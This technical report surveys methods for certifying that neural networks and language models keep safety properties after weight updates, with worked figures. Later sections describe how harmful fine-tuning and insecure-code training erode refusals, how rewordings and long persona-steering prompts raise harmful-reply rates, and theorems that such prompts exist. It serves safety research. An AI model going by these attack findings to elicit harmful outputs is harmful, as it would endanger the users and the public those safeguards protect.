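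TwoSafe handles networks with up to 500 ReLU neurons, whereas the previous method had been tested on at most 15. On an aircraft network with 300 neurons, it proved the stronger version for input changes of up to 0.001. The proof took 182 seconds at a threshold of 99% and 6,742 seconds at 70%, and at 60% the tool timed out after two hours. Excluding the inputs with small margins made the remaining claim much easier to prove.

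In tests on networks that classify rice varieties, Teuber and colleagues found that the speed advantage of differential methods shrank as the difference between the two networks' weights grew. The advantage was also smaller for networks with four hidden layers than for those with two, possibly because approximation errors accumulate. They also proved that deciding Top-1 equivalence is, in the worst case, as hard as verifying a single network, and earlier work had shown the same for equivalence within a tolerance ε. Checking the change is therefore not guaranteed to be easier than checking the updated network.

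The published speedups do not settle this either, because they measure ReluDiff, NeuroDiff and VeryDiff against other ways of proving that two networks are close, not against a fresh safety proof of the updated network. VeryDiff also notes that no available equivalence tool comes with a full argument that its proofs hold despite the rounding errors of real computer arithmetic. A developer would need some extra margin to allow for those errors.

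### Reusing the regions from an old proof

Cheng and Yan reuse the intermediate results of the original proof. For each layer, such a proof can store a region that contains every value the layer can produce on the input domain. The last layer's region lies inside the set of safe outputs.

Their Proposition 4 covers new weights. The old proof carries over if:

- the updated first layer sends every input in the domain into the first stored region
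- each later layer sends everything in the previous stored region into the next one
- the updated last layer sends everything in the region before it into the safe set.

A tool can check each layer separately and in parallel. Together the checks form a complete proof for the updated network, so the developer does not need to calculate how far the outputs moved. Proposition 5 allows a check to span several layers, which requires fewer stored regions but makes each check larger. Proposition 6 applies when the original proof used a simpler network whose outputs include all those of the original. If the simpler network's outputs also include all those of the updated network, the proof still holds.

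The slack here is in the regions that the old proof stored between layers. Suppose a layer multiplies a value between 0 and 4 by a weight of 2, and the old proof stored the region from 0 to 10 for the result. The actual results reach only 8. If an update raises the weight to 2.4, the results reach at most 9.6 and still fit, but a weight of 2.6 produces results up to 10.4, outside the stored region. If the old proof had stored the tightest possible region, 0 to 8, even a weight of 2.01 would fail the check.

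A network may still be safe when a check fails. Cheng and Yan suggest enlarging the region that failed and computing how the later layers transform it, because one of them may bring the values back inside its stored region. In the last layer, the values only have to stay inside the safe set, so any margin between the original outputs and the edge of that set leaves room for some change.

Cheng and Yan also give a numerical example that shows the margin being used up. It concerns a wider input domain with the same weights, and it falls under their Proposition 3. The method needs a Lipschitz constant, a number that limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. In the example:

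- the network has two inputs, each between 1 and 2, and the new domain extends both ranges by 0.01 at each end
- every new input is within 0.02 of an old one (the exact distance is at most about 0.014, which they round up)
- the Lipschitz constant is 100, so outputs on the new inputs can lie at most 100 × 0.02 = 2 beyond the old range
- the old proof places all outputs between 1 and 8, and the safe set runs from −10 to 10.

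The outputs on the wider domain therefore lie between −1 and 10. The change uses 2 of the original's 11 units of room at the lower end and both of its 2 units at the upper end, so the proof succeeds only because the safe set includes 10 itself. If the old outputs had reached 8.1, the same calculation would have given an upper bound of 10.1, and the developer would have needed a more precise bound or a new proof.

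The same arithmetic would work for new weights if the shift of 2 came from a differential verifier instead of a Lipschitz constant. The Lipschitz constant bounds how fast the original network's output changes with its input, which does not by itself limit the effect of changing the weights.

### Certificates based on repeated noisy tests

The methods described so far analyse ranges of values inside the network. Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, which lets it handle larger image classifiers. It adds random noise to an input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If that answer is common enough, the smoothed classifier gives it for every input within a certain distance of the original, called the certified radius.

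Certifying one network by sampling can take hours on only 500 test images, according to *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023). The paper's method reuses the original network's results after quantization or pruning by estimating how often the original and modified networks disagree.

Let *p* be a lower bound on the probability that the original chooses the winning class on a noisy copy. Let ζ be an upper bound on the probability that the two networks give different answers. In the worst case, every disagreement takes a vote away from the winner, so the updated network still chooses that class with probability at least *p* − ζ. The certificate carries over if

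*p − ζ > 1/2*

and the new certified radius is

*σ Φ⁻¹(p − ζ)*

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The margin is the amount by which *p* exceeds one half, and it has to be larger than the measured disagreement. The lead over the runner-up can shrink by 2ζ, but requiring more than half the votes for the winner already allows for this.

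Average values of ζ were small in their tests on two image classifiers, between 0.006 and 0.009 for 8-bit quantization and between 0.008 and 0.010 after removing the smallest 10% of weights. With ζ = 0.01 and σ = 1, the formula gives:

| Original's winning probability | Original radius | Radius after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.23 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 0.52 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
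| 0.505 | 0.013 | no certificate |

The same update shrinks the first input's radius by about 4% and the third input's by half, and it removes the last input's certificate. The method estimates ζ separately for each input.

The method saves time because a probability near zero takes fewer samples to estimate than one near one half. For the same precision, a probability of 0.05 takes about 41,500 samples and a probability of 0.5 takes about 216,900. Ugare and colleagues also store the original network's answers and run the updated network on the same noisy copies. Their method was up to 4.1 times as fast as certifying from scratch. When the original's winning probability is already close to 1, using ζ gains nothing, so the method samples the updated network directly.

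These certificates hold with high statistical confidence, and the chance of error in measuring ζ adds to the chance of error in the original certificate. Each certificate covers only inputs near one test input.

### Proving the property again with the old proof as a guide

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool whose approach needs no margin to be valid. IVAN builds on branch-and-bound verifiers, which divide a hard problem into easier cases. The verifier first computes a rough lower bound on a quantity that must not be negative. If the bound is negative but the verifier has found no real violation, it splits the problem into cases, for instance by whether a certain neuron's total is negative. It continues until it has proved every case or found an input that breaks the property.

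IVAN saves the tree of splits from the original proof and starts from it when checking the updated network. It recomputes the bounds for every final case using the new weights. If the new bounds don't prove the property for a case, IVAN splits that case further or finds a real violation. An unhelpful tree can therefore waste time but cannot lead to a false proof.

In a small worked example, a verifier that starts from scratch needs nine bound calculations and four decisions about where to split. Reusing the old tree reduces this to five calculations and no decisions. IVAN also removes splits that helped little in the original proof, which leaves three calculations.

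On average, Ugare and colleagues made verification 2.4 times as fast for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for the aircraft networks, with a maximum speedup of 43 times. They compared their method with a full proof of the same property on the updated network, so these speedups are more relevant to a developer than the larger ones for proving equivalence.

A margin still affects how much time the developer saves. If the bounds in the old proof were well above zero in every case, a small change to the weights will usually leave all those cases proved, and IVAN can finish without new splits. If some bounds were only just above zero, the update can push them below it, and IVAN has to redo more of the work. The researchers derive a limit on weight changes within which the old and new trees are identical. Beyond that limit, the trees were often still similar, including for large networks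 after quantization, so the old proof remained useful.

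## How large a margin a given change in weights requires

Differential verifiers such as VeryDiff directly bound how much a network's outputs change, but researchers have tested them only on small networks. For a large language model, a developer can still measure the change in weights by subtracting the old weights from the new ones. The developer then needs a bound on how much a weight change of that size can change the outputs.

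### From weight distance to margin

The usual measure of weight change is the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each weight. If only two weights change, one by 0.3 and the other by 0.4, the distance is 0.5. Small changes add up in a large model. Changing each of 7 billion weights by 0.0001 gives a distance of about 8.4.

A Lipschitz constant turns this distance into a limit on output change. Cheng and Yan used such a constant for changes to the input, but here it has to cover changes to the weights. If the constant is *L* and the weights move a distance *D*, the scores together move by at most *L* × *D*, also measured as an L2 distance. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, prove that an update can change a classifier's correct choice only if

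*margin ≤ √2 × L × D*

A margin above √2 × *L* × *D* therefore guarantees that the choice stays the same.

The factor is √2 instead of 2 because *L* limits the combined movement of all the scores. The most harmful update lowers the winning score by *LD*/√2 and raises the runner-up by the same amount. The theorem also covers other ways of measuring distance, and the factor becomes 2 when the measure is the largest single change.

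For the last layer, *L* is the L2 norm of the values that enter it (the square root of the sum of their squares). If those values are 3 and 4, *L* is 5, and an update of distance 0.1 can lower the margin by up to √2 × 5 × 0.1, or about 0.71. An update reaches this limit if it lowers the winner's weights and raises the runner-up's, both in proportion to the incoming values. For an earlier layer, *L* also depends on how much the later layers can amplify a change.

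Evans and Tanner also derive an exact formula for the smallest change to a single layer that produces a chosen output. It applies when the later layers can be inverted, at least locally. They tested it on a five-layer classifier by training one layer at a time to switch the class of one input, with a penalty on large changes. For the fourth layer, the formula gave a minimum of 0.104. Training switched the class with a change of 0.110 and failed with a change of 0.090. The first layer needed a change of at least 0.421, about four times as much. They also prove that allowing changes in more layers never increases the minimum change required, so a developer who updates the whole network can't rely on the minimum for a single layer.

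### A test on a pruned image classifier

Evans and Tanner applied the √2 bound to ResNet18, an image classifier they had trained to misclassify certain images after pruning. For one image, they removed increasing shares of the weights and compared the bound with what happened. The margin before pruning was 2.55 and *L* was about 564.

| Weights removed | L2 distance | Margin the bound requires | Actual margin after pruning |
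|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0020 | 1.61 | 2.55 |
| 12% | 0.0135 | 10.76 | 2.55 |
| 16% | 0.0726 | 57.77 | 1.23 |
| 17% | 0.0914 | 72.87 | −2.83 |

At 10% pruning, the margin is larger than the bound requires, which guarantees that the class won't change, and it didn't. At 12% there is no guarantee, although the margin was still 2.55. The class first changed at 17%, where the bound would have required a margin 29 times larger than the image had. By the same formula, a margin of 2.55 covers a distance of at most 0.0032. In this test, the guarantee therefore ended at less than a twentieth of the distance at which pruning first changed the class.

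The guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because Evans and Tanner estimated *L* instead of certifying it. They measured how steeply the scores respond to weight changes only at the original weights and for this one image. The response may be steeper between the original and updated weights. For example, suppose an output equals 10*w*², and *w* rises from 0.1 to 0.2. The slope at 0.1 is 2, which implies an increase of 0.2, but the output rises by 0.3. A certified *L* would have to cover every set of weights between the original and the update.

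Their method can also give rough estimates for language models. They applied it to low-rank compression of Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft. This compression replaces a table of weights with one built from fewer independent patterns. Using the √2 bound, they estimated that the compression could keep as few as about 2,100 of 2,560 patterns without changing the outputs on their validation samples. A less cautious estimate, based on the exact formula, was about 1,900. They describe this second estimate as a tool for sensitivity analysis, not a formal certificate.

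### How loose certified constants are for transformers

The simplest way to certify a Lipschitz constant is to find the most that each layer can stretch its input and multiply these factors. The product is a valid upper bound but usually far too high, because it is reached only if each layer's output points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Ten layers that can each double their input give a product of 1,024, even if no real input grows that much. Computing the exact constant is too hard for all but small networks, so researchers use upper bounds.

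*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the product becomes for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. An ordinary transformer has no finite bound of this type, because the output of its attention mechanism can change arbitrarily steeply at some inputs. The researchers therefore changed the attention mechanism and, throughout training, limited how much each layer could stretch its input.

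A transformer normally adds each block's output to its input, so even a block that doesn't stretch its input can double the bound. Twenty-four such blocks would multiply it by nearly 17 million. Newhouse and colleagues also replaced this sum with a weighted average of input and output, which avoids the growth as long as each block's own stretch factor stays at 1.

With 145 million weights and a bound of 10, their transformer predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to loosen the limits on the layers until the bound reached 10²⁶⁴. The resulting model's behaviour was much less extreme than this number suggests. On a sample of 393,000 tokens, the largest value inside it was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. They acknowledge that the bound may be loose and leave tighter methods for future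 work. Small models did better. A transformer with 2 million weights learned to imitate Shakespeare's text well with a bound below 2.

These bounds apply to changes in the input, but bounds for changes in the weights have the same problem. When an update alters an early layer, the later layers receive a different input, so the effect on the output depends on how much they can amplify that difference. If a developer had to use a constant of 10²⁶⁴ for the weights, a margin of 10 would only cover weight changes smaller than 10⁻²⁶³, which is too small a number for standard 32-bit arithmetic to represent.

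### Averaging over noisy copies of the weights

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, use randomized smoothing, so they don't need a Lipschitz constant of the model itself. They add noise with standard deviation σ to the weights instead of the input. The smoothed score is the average score of the noisy copies of the model. The score can be any number between 0 and 1, such as the share of harmful requests that a model handles safely.

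If the original's smoothed score is *s* and an update moves the weights a distance *D*, the updated model's smoothed score is at least

*Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − D/σ)*

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations on the bell curve into a probability, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse.

The noisy copies of the original model form a cloud around its weights, and those of the updated model form a second cloud around the new weights. If *D* is small compared with σ, the two clouds overlap almost completely. Most noisy copies of the updated model could then just as easily have come from the original, so the two average scores cannot differ by much. This holds for any fine-tuning, including an attacker's, no matter how erratically the model's behavior changes with its weights.

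In their main example, Chen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model with about 7 billion weights, on a set of harmful requests called AdvBench. With σ at 0.003, they established that the smoothed safety score was at least 0.9, which is 1.28 standard deviations above one half. An update of distance 0.003 subtracts one standard deviation, leaving 0.28, which guarantees a score of about 0.61. At a distance of 0.0038, the guaranteed score falls to 0.5.

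A higher starting score extends the guarantee. With the same σ, the formula gives:

| Original smoothed score | Guaranteed score at distance 0.001 | Guaranteed score at distance 0.003 | Distance at which the guarantee is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.0038 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.0070 |
| 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.98 | 0.0093 |

The margin is the number of standard deviations between the original model's smoothed score and the lowest acceptable score, and it must be at least *D*/σ. Cutting the smoothed failure rate from 10% to 1% nearly doubles the distance in the last column, but cutting it again to 0.1% increases that distance by only about a third.

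The theorem's guarantee covers only the noised model, so it does not apply if a developer fine-tunes the model and deploys it without noise. Chen and colleagues suggest drawing the noise once and deploying that copy, and they report that a single draw performs about as well as the average of many. The score is an average over the AdvBench requests, so it does not show which of them the updated model will still refuse.

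### How far real fine-tuning moves the weights

Chen and colleagues measured the distance for several real updates to the same model. The last column compares each distance with 0.0038, the distance at which the guarantee reaches 0.5.

| Update | L2 distance | Multiple of 0.0038 |
|---|---|---|
| Short training on AdvBench's harmful examples | 0.071 | about 18 |
| Training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, with small steps | 0.25 | about 65 |
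| The same with steps about three times as large | 3.14 | about 820 |
| From the pre-trained model to the official chat model | 25.98 | about 6,800 |
| From the chat model to its official long-context version | 152.06 | about 40,000 |

None of these updates is close to the guaranteed region. Chen and colleagues reach the same conclusion, though they put the edge of the region at a distance of 0.01, where the formula with the values above guarantees a score of only 0.02. An appendix gives σ as 0.03 instead of 0.003. With that value, the guaranteed score would fall to 0.5 at a distance of 0.038, still only about half the shortest distance in the table.

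Other measured distances are similar. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports squared distances, which correspond to distances of about 19 between BLOOM-560m and its fine-tuned version BLOOMZ, and about 10 between Pythia-2.8b and dolly-v2-3b. These figures leave out some of the weights. Each distance was at most 8% of the L2 length of the original weights, so an update can be small relative to the model and still be thousands of times too large for the guarantee.

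Very light fine-tuning moves the weights much less. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights, using tiny steps and one example per step. They report a distance of 0.000013 after one step and 0.0035 after 256 steps. LoRA, which trains small add-on tables instead of the full weights, gave distances 250 to 3,000 times smaller. They don't define the distance in detail, so these figures may not be on the same scale as the others. If they are, 256 steps of full fine-tuning would move the weights nearly the full distance that a smoothed score of 0.9 allows at σ = 0.003. Their test, designed to detect unannounced changes to models that companies offer online, could detect even a single step of full fine-tuning from the probabilities of the first output token.

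The formulas also give the margin required for an ordinary update, such as the Alpaca run with its distance of 3.14. With σ at 0.003, this distance is over 1,000 standard deviations. To guarantee a smoothed score of even 0.5 after the update, the original's smoothed failure rate would have to be about one in 10²³⁸⁰⁰⁰, which no test could establish. Under the √2 bound, with the *L* of 564 from the image classifier, the same distance would require a margin of about 2,500, but the image in that test had a margin of 2.55. A language model's *L* may be quite different, but it would have to be far smaller for the bound to be useful.

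The guaranteed distance grows in proportion to the noise σ, so guaranteeing a distance of 3.14 with a smoothed score of 0.9 would require a σ of about 2.5. Qwen2.5-7B would not work with that much noise. It solved 88% of coding problems without noise, 80% with noise of 0.003 per weight and none with noise of 0.006.

### Random, fine-tuning and worst-case directions

Fine-tuned models often keep working even when their weights have moved much farther than the guarantee covers, because the damage depends heavily on the direction of the change. Chen and colleagues compared directions by scaling each direction to the same length and checking the model's scores along it.

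When a model's weights move in a random direction, its performance barely changes up to a certain distance and then collapses. The stable region is called a basin. Qwen2.5-7B kept a perfect safety score with noise of up to 0.001 per weight, and its scores for mathematics and general knowledge stayed the same up to 0.0015. The basin grew with model size and was nearly twice as wide in the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model as in the 7-billion-weight one.

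Noise of 0.003 on each of 7 billion weights moves the model a total distance of about 251, roughly 65,000 times the 0.0038 that the theorem covers. Random noise can move the model this far because it spreads over billions of directions, with only about 0.003 of movement along any particular one. The theorem covers a much shorter distance because it has to allow for an update that moves the model entirely in the most harmful direction.

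Chen and colleagues used an optimiser to search for the direction of weight change that did the most damage. Every capability collapsed at the smallest step they tried along that direction, in all three models they tested.

Fine-tuning falls between these extremes:

- The direction towards Qwen2.5-7B's official long-context version behaved much like a random one, and the model stayed safe within the basin.
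- The direction of training on Alpaca had a narrower basin with sharper edges, even though the Alpaca instructions are ordinary ones.
- The direction of training on AdvBench's harmful examples destroyed the model's safety quickly but left its mathematics, coding and general knowledge intact.

They also tested a direction based on code with hidden security flaws. Other researchers had found that training on such code makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The safety basin was much narrower along this direction than along the direction for secure code, but the basin for general knowledge was about equally wide along both. A developer who checks only general performance after an update could therefore miss a loss of safety.

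Chen and colleagues propose that random noise gives an upper limit on the damage from benign fine-tuning, because fine-tuning is meant to improve the model and noise is not. Their own results are hard to reconcile with this if both changes move the weights the same distance, because the Alpaca direction did more damage than a random one. In a separate experiment with a model of 127 million weights, random noise with a total length of about 390 raised the model's prediction error on its original kind of text from 3.05 to 7.41. Fine-tuning on other web text raised it to 8.53 after moving the weights a distance of only about 4.

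Random noise was more useful for comparing ways of training the original model. Chen and colleagues trained one version with noise added to its weights so that it would perform well across a wider region of weights. This model tolerated noise better than the standard model and lost less performance when fine-tuned. Its prediction error on the same web text rose from 3.11 to 6.69, while the standard model's rose from 3.05 to 8.53. Noise can therefore help predict which of two models will be more robust, but it does not show how far a particular update can safely move the weights.

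### A certified box of weights

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues work in the opposite order, first certifying a region of weights and then forcing every update to stay inside it. They call this region a locally invariant domain. In practice it is a box, which sets a lowest and a highest allowed value for each weight.

They certify a box with interval propagation, which carries ranges of values through the network. Suppose a network multiplies an input of 2 by one weight and then by another, and each weight may lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The first result lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and the second between 1.62 and 2.42. For a classifier, this gives a range for each class's score. The classifier is certain to be right on a test example if the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class. The share of test examples that meet this condition is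 a lower limit on accuracy for every set of weights in the box. The calculation takes at most about four times as long as running the network normally.

The margin on each example therefore limits how far each weight may move. Suppose a single layer receives 1,000 values with an average size of 0.03, and each weight may move by 0.01. Each score can then move by up to 1,000 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.3, so the example counts as certain only if its margin is above 0.6. If the margin were 0.3, each weight would have to move by less than 0.005.

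An optimiser widens the box, which is the set of allowed ranges for the weights, as long as the certified accuracy stays above the required level. The developer can then use any training method and any data. If training pushes a weight outside its range, a step called projection moves it back to the nearest allowed value. For example, if the range is 0.42 to 0.58 and training produces 0.70, projection sets the weight to 0.58. To protect several earlier tasks, the developer keeps the weights within the overlap of the tasks' boxes.

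The method explicitly requires the original model to be safe, but the model also needs to exceed the safety requirement by some margin. If the required accuracy is 90% and the original model scores exactly 90%, the box of allowed weight changes cannot include any change that might make even one correct answer wrong, unless that change is certain to make a wrong answer correct.

Testing on a finite sample requires a larger margin. With 1,000 test examples and 99% confidence, the standard correction for a score between 0 and 1 is 4.8 percentage points. To certify an error rate of at most 10%, a developer must therefore show that the worst error rate in the box, measured on those examples, is at most 5.2%.

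The certified score is an average, so a model certified at 90% accuracy can still fail on a tenth of the inputs. The average may hide failures on the most dangerous requests.

In a test on hate speech, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used five language models to convert comments into lists of numbers, and trained a small classifier on each model's lists. They certified a box for the classifier's accuracy on its original data set, then updated the classifier on five others. On the new data, the updated classifiers were sometimes slightly less accurate than those trained with a standard method without guarantees, but sometimes matched or beat them. The certified minimum accuracy on the original data was lower than the accuracy the updated classifiers kept, but still high enough to be informative. They found a similar pattern when they updated an English sentiment classifier on other languages.

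A box can be valid but too restrictive to be useful. In a test on handwritten digits, a network restricted to its box averaged only 20% accuracy on the new digits. When the researchers used a small sample of the new data to decide which weights should have room to change, the average rose to 73%, though results varied widely between runs.

In both language tests, the update changed only one layer on top of a language model whose weights stayed fixed. Interval propagation works well there because it has few steps where it can lose precision. In deeper networks, it loses precision at every layer because it does not track how values vary together, and later layers can amplify the error.

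As a result, the boxes tend to be narrow for early layers and wider for late ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that in sufficiently deep networks the early layers may become effectively frozen. Their method can in principle certify a box for a large language model, but the box would probably leave very little room for fine-tuning that changes every layer.

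## Why the margin must hold on every relevant input

The certified boxes of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues and the smoothed scores of Chen and colleagues both guarantee an average over many inputs. The margin condition is stricter because it fails if even one request has too little margin.

### What averages and test scores miss

An average margin can hide inputs with a small margin. In the earlier example, the margin averaged 0.30 but fell to 0.05 in the middle of the range. Such inputs can make up a large share of requests. If no margin can exceed 5, the average can be 4 while almost 22% of requests have a margin below 0.4 and the rest have a margin of 5.

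A test set can miss every input that has too little margin. If one input in 10,000 is like this, 1,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of including none of them. Passing every test only puts an upper limit on the failure rate, which is about 3 divided by the number of tests at 95% confidence.

| Random tests, all passed | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Chance of missing every bad input if 1 in 10,000 is bad |
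|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 90% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 74% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

Small differences in reliability matter at the scale of a public chatbot. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) compares a model that is right 99.9% of the time with one that is right 99.999% of the time. Over a million queries, the first fails about 1,000 times and the second about 10 times. Yet the less reliable model has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 random tests without a failure.

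Developers can learn more from the same tests by recording the margin on each input. If the smallest margin among 3,000 random inputs is 0.5, then at 95% confidence at most about 0.1% of all inputs have a margin below 0.5. An update that lowers margins by no more than 0.4 can therefore cause failures on at most about 0.1% of inputs. Recording only that all 3,000 inputs passed would not give this bound, because every margin might be 0.01.

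Language models add another difficulty, because one safe reply to a request doesn't show that the next will be safe. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models without trying to trick them. They recorded each model's greedy reply, produced by always picking the most probable next token. They then sampled 10,000 replies to each request and had another AI model judge them.

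| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo-3-7B is nearly perfect by the single-reply test, but it gave at least one harmful reply to more than a sixth of the requests. The judge makes mistakes, so some of these replies may have been harmless.

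### Why a search cannot certify the smallest margin

Red-teamers search for inputs that make a model fail, and they find weak spots much faster than random testing does. If they find a request with a margin of 0.3, the smallest margin in the domain is at most 0.3, and further searching can only lower that figure. The margin condition requires a lower bound, a number that no margin in the domain falls below, and a search can establish one only if it covers the whole domain.

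*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes a case in which searching for failures is hopeless. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code designed to be impractical to reverse. Finding an input that produces a particular code would take far too much computation, so a search would find no failures even if such inputs existed. The paper also notes that a model trained to resist one search method often remains vulnerable to others.

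Small changes in wording can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues used the chatbot Grok-3 to reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, again without any tricks. For a request asking how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful reply to the original wording about once in a million attempts, but to one of the rewordings 19% of the time. If the property allows a failure rate of 0.1%, the original wording has almost the largest possible margin, while the rewording violates the property. A developer who wants to claim that a model refuses a request therefore has to consider every way of phrasing it.

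### What long prompts can do

For unrestricted prompts, the smallest margin may be zero or negative. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem of this kind in a framework called Behavior Expectation Bounds. The framework scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness. The model's behaviour after a prompt is the average score of the sentences the model might write next.

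They treat the model as a mixture of two writers, one badly behaved and one well behaved. Before any prompt, the bad writer has a weight of α, which may be tiny. The theorem makes two further assumptions:

- After any prompt, the bad writer's average score is at most γ, a negative number.
- The two writers remain distinguishable. As the bad writer's text grows longer, the average KL divergence between the two writers' next sentences stays above a fixed number β.

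Under these assumptions, for any small positive ε, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is at most

*(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β*

The proof resembles working out which of two people wrote an anonymous letter. Each sentence typical of the bad writer multiplies the odds that the bad writer wrote the letter by about *e^β*, which is about 148 if β is 5. Five such sentences raise odds of one in a billion to about 70 to 1, and the model then continues the text mostly as the bad writer would.

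Making the bad behaviour rarer helps little, because the length depends on the logarithm of α. With β at 5 and ε at 0.1, the formula gives a length of 3.5 sentences when α is one in a million and 4.9 sentences when it is one in a billion. Sampling 100 replies and keeping the best-behaved one raises the limit by less than one sentence.

Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They could not extract a bad writer from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used its text as the prompt. From the first few sentences they estimated that the original model's behaviour would change after about three sentences, and it changed at roughly that point. A standard instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

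The theorem's popular summary, that a long enough prompt can trigger any behaviour that has a non-zero probability, leaves out the assumptions. If a model writes a harmful sentence once in a million sentences, regardless of what came before, no prompt can make that behaviour more likely. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because it contains no persistent bad writer. Real models do take on personas from their prompts, which makes the assumption plausible for many behaviours, but Wolf and colleagues leave the question of how well real models fit the mixture to future work. Their experiment used a stand-in for the bad writer and covered only two behaviours in one family of models.

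The theorem also guarantees only that a harmful prompt exists, not that an attacker can find it. A developer still can't certify a property that must hold for every prompt, because one bad prompt violates it. Suppose γ is −0.9 and ε is 0.1. Some prompt then brings the average score below −0.8, which is possible only if the next sentence has a negative score more than 80% of the time. If the property limits bad sentences to 0.1%, the margin on that prompt is about −80 percentage points. The original model therefore violates the property before any update, and no bound on the change can fix that.

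*Mission Impossible* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from different assumptions. Its adversary can change the prompt to move the model's output distribution towards the harmful region, but only by up to a fixed distance. This adversary can probably find a prompt that works unless the model's outputs are concentrated in an extremely safe area. If every output distribution is farther from the harmful region than the adversary can move it, none of the adversary's prompts will work. This is the same margin condition, applied to changes in the prompt instead of the weights.

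### Restricting the domain

A developer can avoid the problem of unrestricted prompts by claiming the property for a smaller domain. The aircraft networks that differential verifiers handle take a few numbers within fixed ranges, which makes a proof over the whole domain possible. A language model could have a small domain too. If users fill in a form with three menus of 50, 20 and 30 options, there are 30,000 possible inputs, and the developer can measure the margin on all of them to find the exact minimum.

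The system then has to enforce the domain whenever it runs, because the proof does not cover inputs outside it. Software can apply some rules exactly, such as a maximum length or a list of permitted entries. A rule such as "no questions about weapons" is harder to enforce. Developers usually use another model to classify requests, and this classifier makes mistakes and has margins of its own. If an update also changes the classifier, the developer has to verify that change as well.

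Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail, but the limit would have to be severe. For the Llama models they studied, they estimate ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With ε at 0.1, the formula then gives lengths of about one to seven sentences, and a shorter prompt might also work. Limiting the length of each message would not be enough, because they also prove a version of the theorem for conversations made up of shorter messages. The user can still succeed, but needs more text in total because the model's well-behaved replies are evidence against the bad writer.

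### Estimating how often the margin is too small

If the domain has to stay open, the developer can replace "every input" with a probability over a stated distribution of inputs. An update can make the original model fail only on inputs where the margin was no larger than the possible change, so

*share of inputs that fail after the update ≤ share of inputs with m(x) ≤ e(x)*

If 0.01% of requests have too little margin, at most 0.01% can fail after the update. The developer then has to estimate this small share instead of finding the smallest margin. With ordinary random testing, estimating a share of 0.01% with a standard error equal to 1% of that share takes about 100 million tests.

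Importance sampling reduces this number. The evaluator draws more of the inputs that are likely to fail and gives each one less weight. For example, if failures occur once in 100,000 inputs and the evaluator makes them 1,000 times as common, 10,000 draws should produce about 100 failures. Each counts as one thousandth of a failure, which gives the correct rate of one in 100,000. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* describes a method that uses a small number of runs to find where failures are concentrated. The method achieved standard errors of about 1% for models with error rates between 0.1% and 0.01%.

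Wu and Hilton set up an early test of such methods for language models. They used networks with one, two or four layers and inputs made of randomly chosen tokens, and defined the rare event as one particular token receiving the highest logit. They ran each network on 4.3 billion inputs to get reference probabilities, then selected events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They tested how well each method could estimate these probabilities with only 65,536 runs.

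Importance sampling did best, but it still has to find inputs that cause the event, so it fails wherever a search would fail. For this reason, Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolating from the values inside the network. One of these methods splits each set of internal values into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. It assumes the two parts vary independently. This method was less accurate than importance sampling but better than random testing.

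Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, ran a new method on the same test. The method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. If one sample in ten reaches the first step, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, the probability of reaching the fifth step is one in 100,000. They applied the method to the network's internal values, which they modeled with a fitted probability distribution.

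Each method made a different kind of error:

- Importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest events, because it found no example.
- Recombining internal values gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest events.
- The new step-by-step method was less biased, but its errors varied more from one event to another.

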